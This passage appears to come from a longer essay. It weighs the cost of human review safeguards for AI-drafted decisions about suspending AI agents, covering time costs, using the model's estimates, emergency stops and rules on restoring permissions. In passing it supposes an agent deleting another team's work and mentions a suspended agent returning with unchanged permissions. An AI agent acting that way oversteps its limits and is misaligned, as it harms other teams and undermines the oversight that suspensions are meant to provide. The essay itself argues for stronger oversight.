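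AI drafting can save more time on longer documents, which leaves more time for oversight. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a full day. Spending another 18 minutes on such a report would barely reduce the time saved. But longer documents also contain more open points, so recording and comparing them would take longer than it does for a suspension memo.

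Whether the time is well spent also depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. Over 100 cases, 18 minutes each comes to 30 hours. If the safeguards prevented 5 wrong decisions per 100 cases, which is a guess until someone runs the experiment, reviewers would spend 6 hours for each one prevented. That is worthwhile if a wrong decision lets an agent delete another team's work, but not if it delays a routine clean-up by a day.

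Safeguards that reduce how much people rely on the AI can also make decisions worse when the AI has more relevant information than they do. A model with access to the company's last 200 investigations could estimate duration much more accurately than a reviewer who has handled three. The reviewer should write down their own figure, then ask for the model's estimate and the cases behind it. This takes longer than leaving the estimate blank in the draft, but it lets the reviewer use the model's information.

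In an emergency, the reviewer should stop the agent immediately and work through the considerations afterwards. A suspension that lasts until the full decision is signed needs only one line of explanation. The reviewer may later feel inclined to defend the suspension, so someone else could make the full decision if the case is serious.

Reviewers with forty cases in an afternoon will probably start copying their lists of considerations from one form to the next. The records would look thorough without showing that anybody had thought about the case, which might be worse than no records, because managers and courts would trust them. It would be better for reviewers to record the outcome and open points in every case, which takes two minutes, and use the full workflow for serious cases and a random tenth of the rest. The random cases would also show whether cases that seem routine really are.

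A rule can settle some open points so that a reviewer doesn't have to judge them each time. The company could require that every suspension last until the investigation closes and that nobody restore an agent's permissions without checking them. A model drafting the memo would then not need to invent a duration, and the agent in the suspension case would not have gone back to work on the eighth day with the same permissions.
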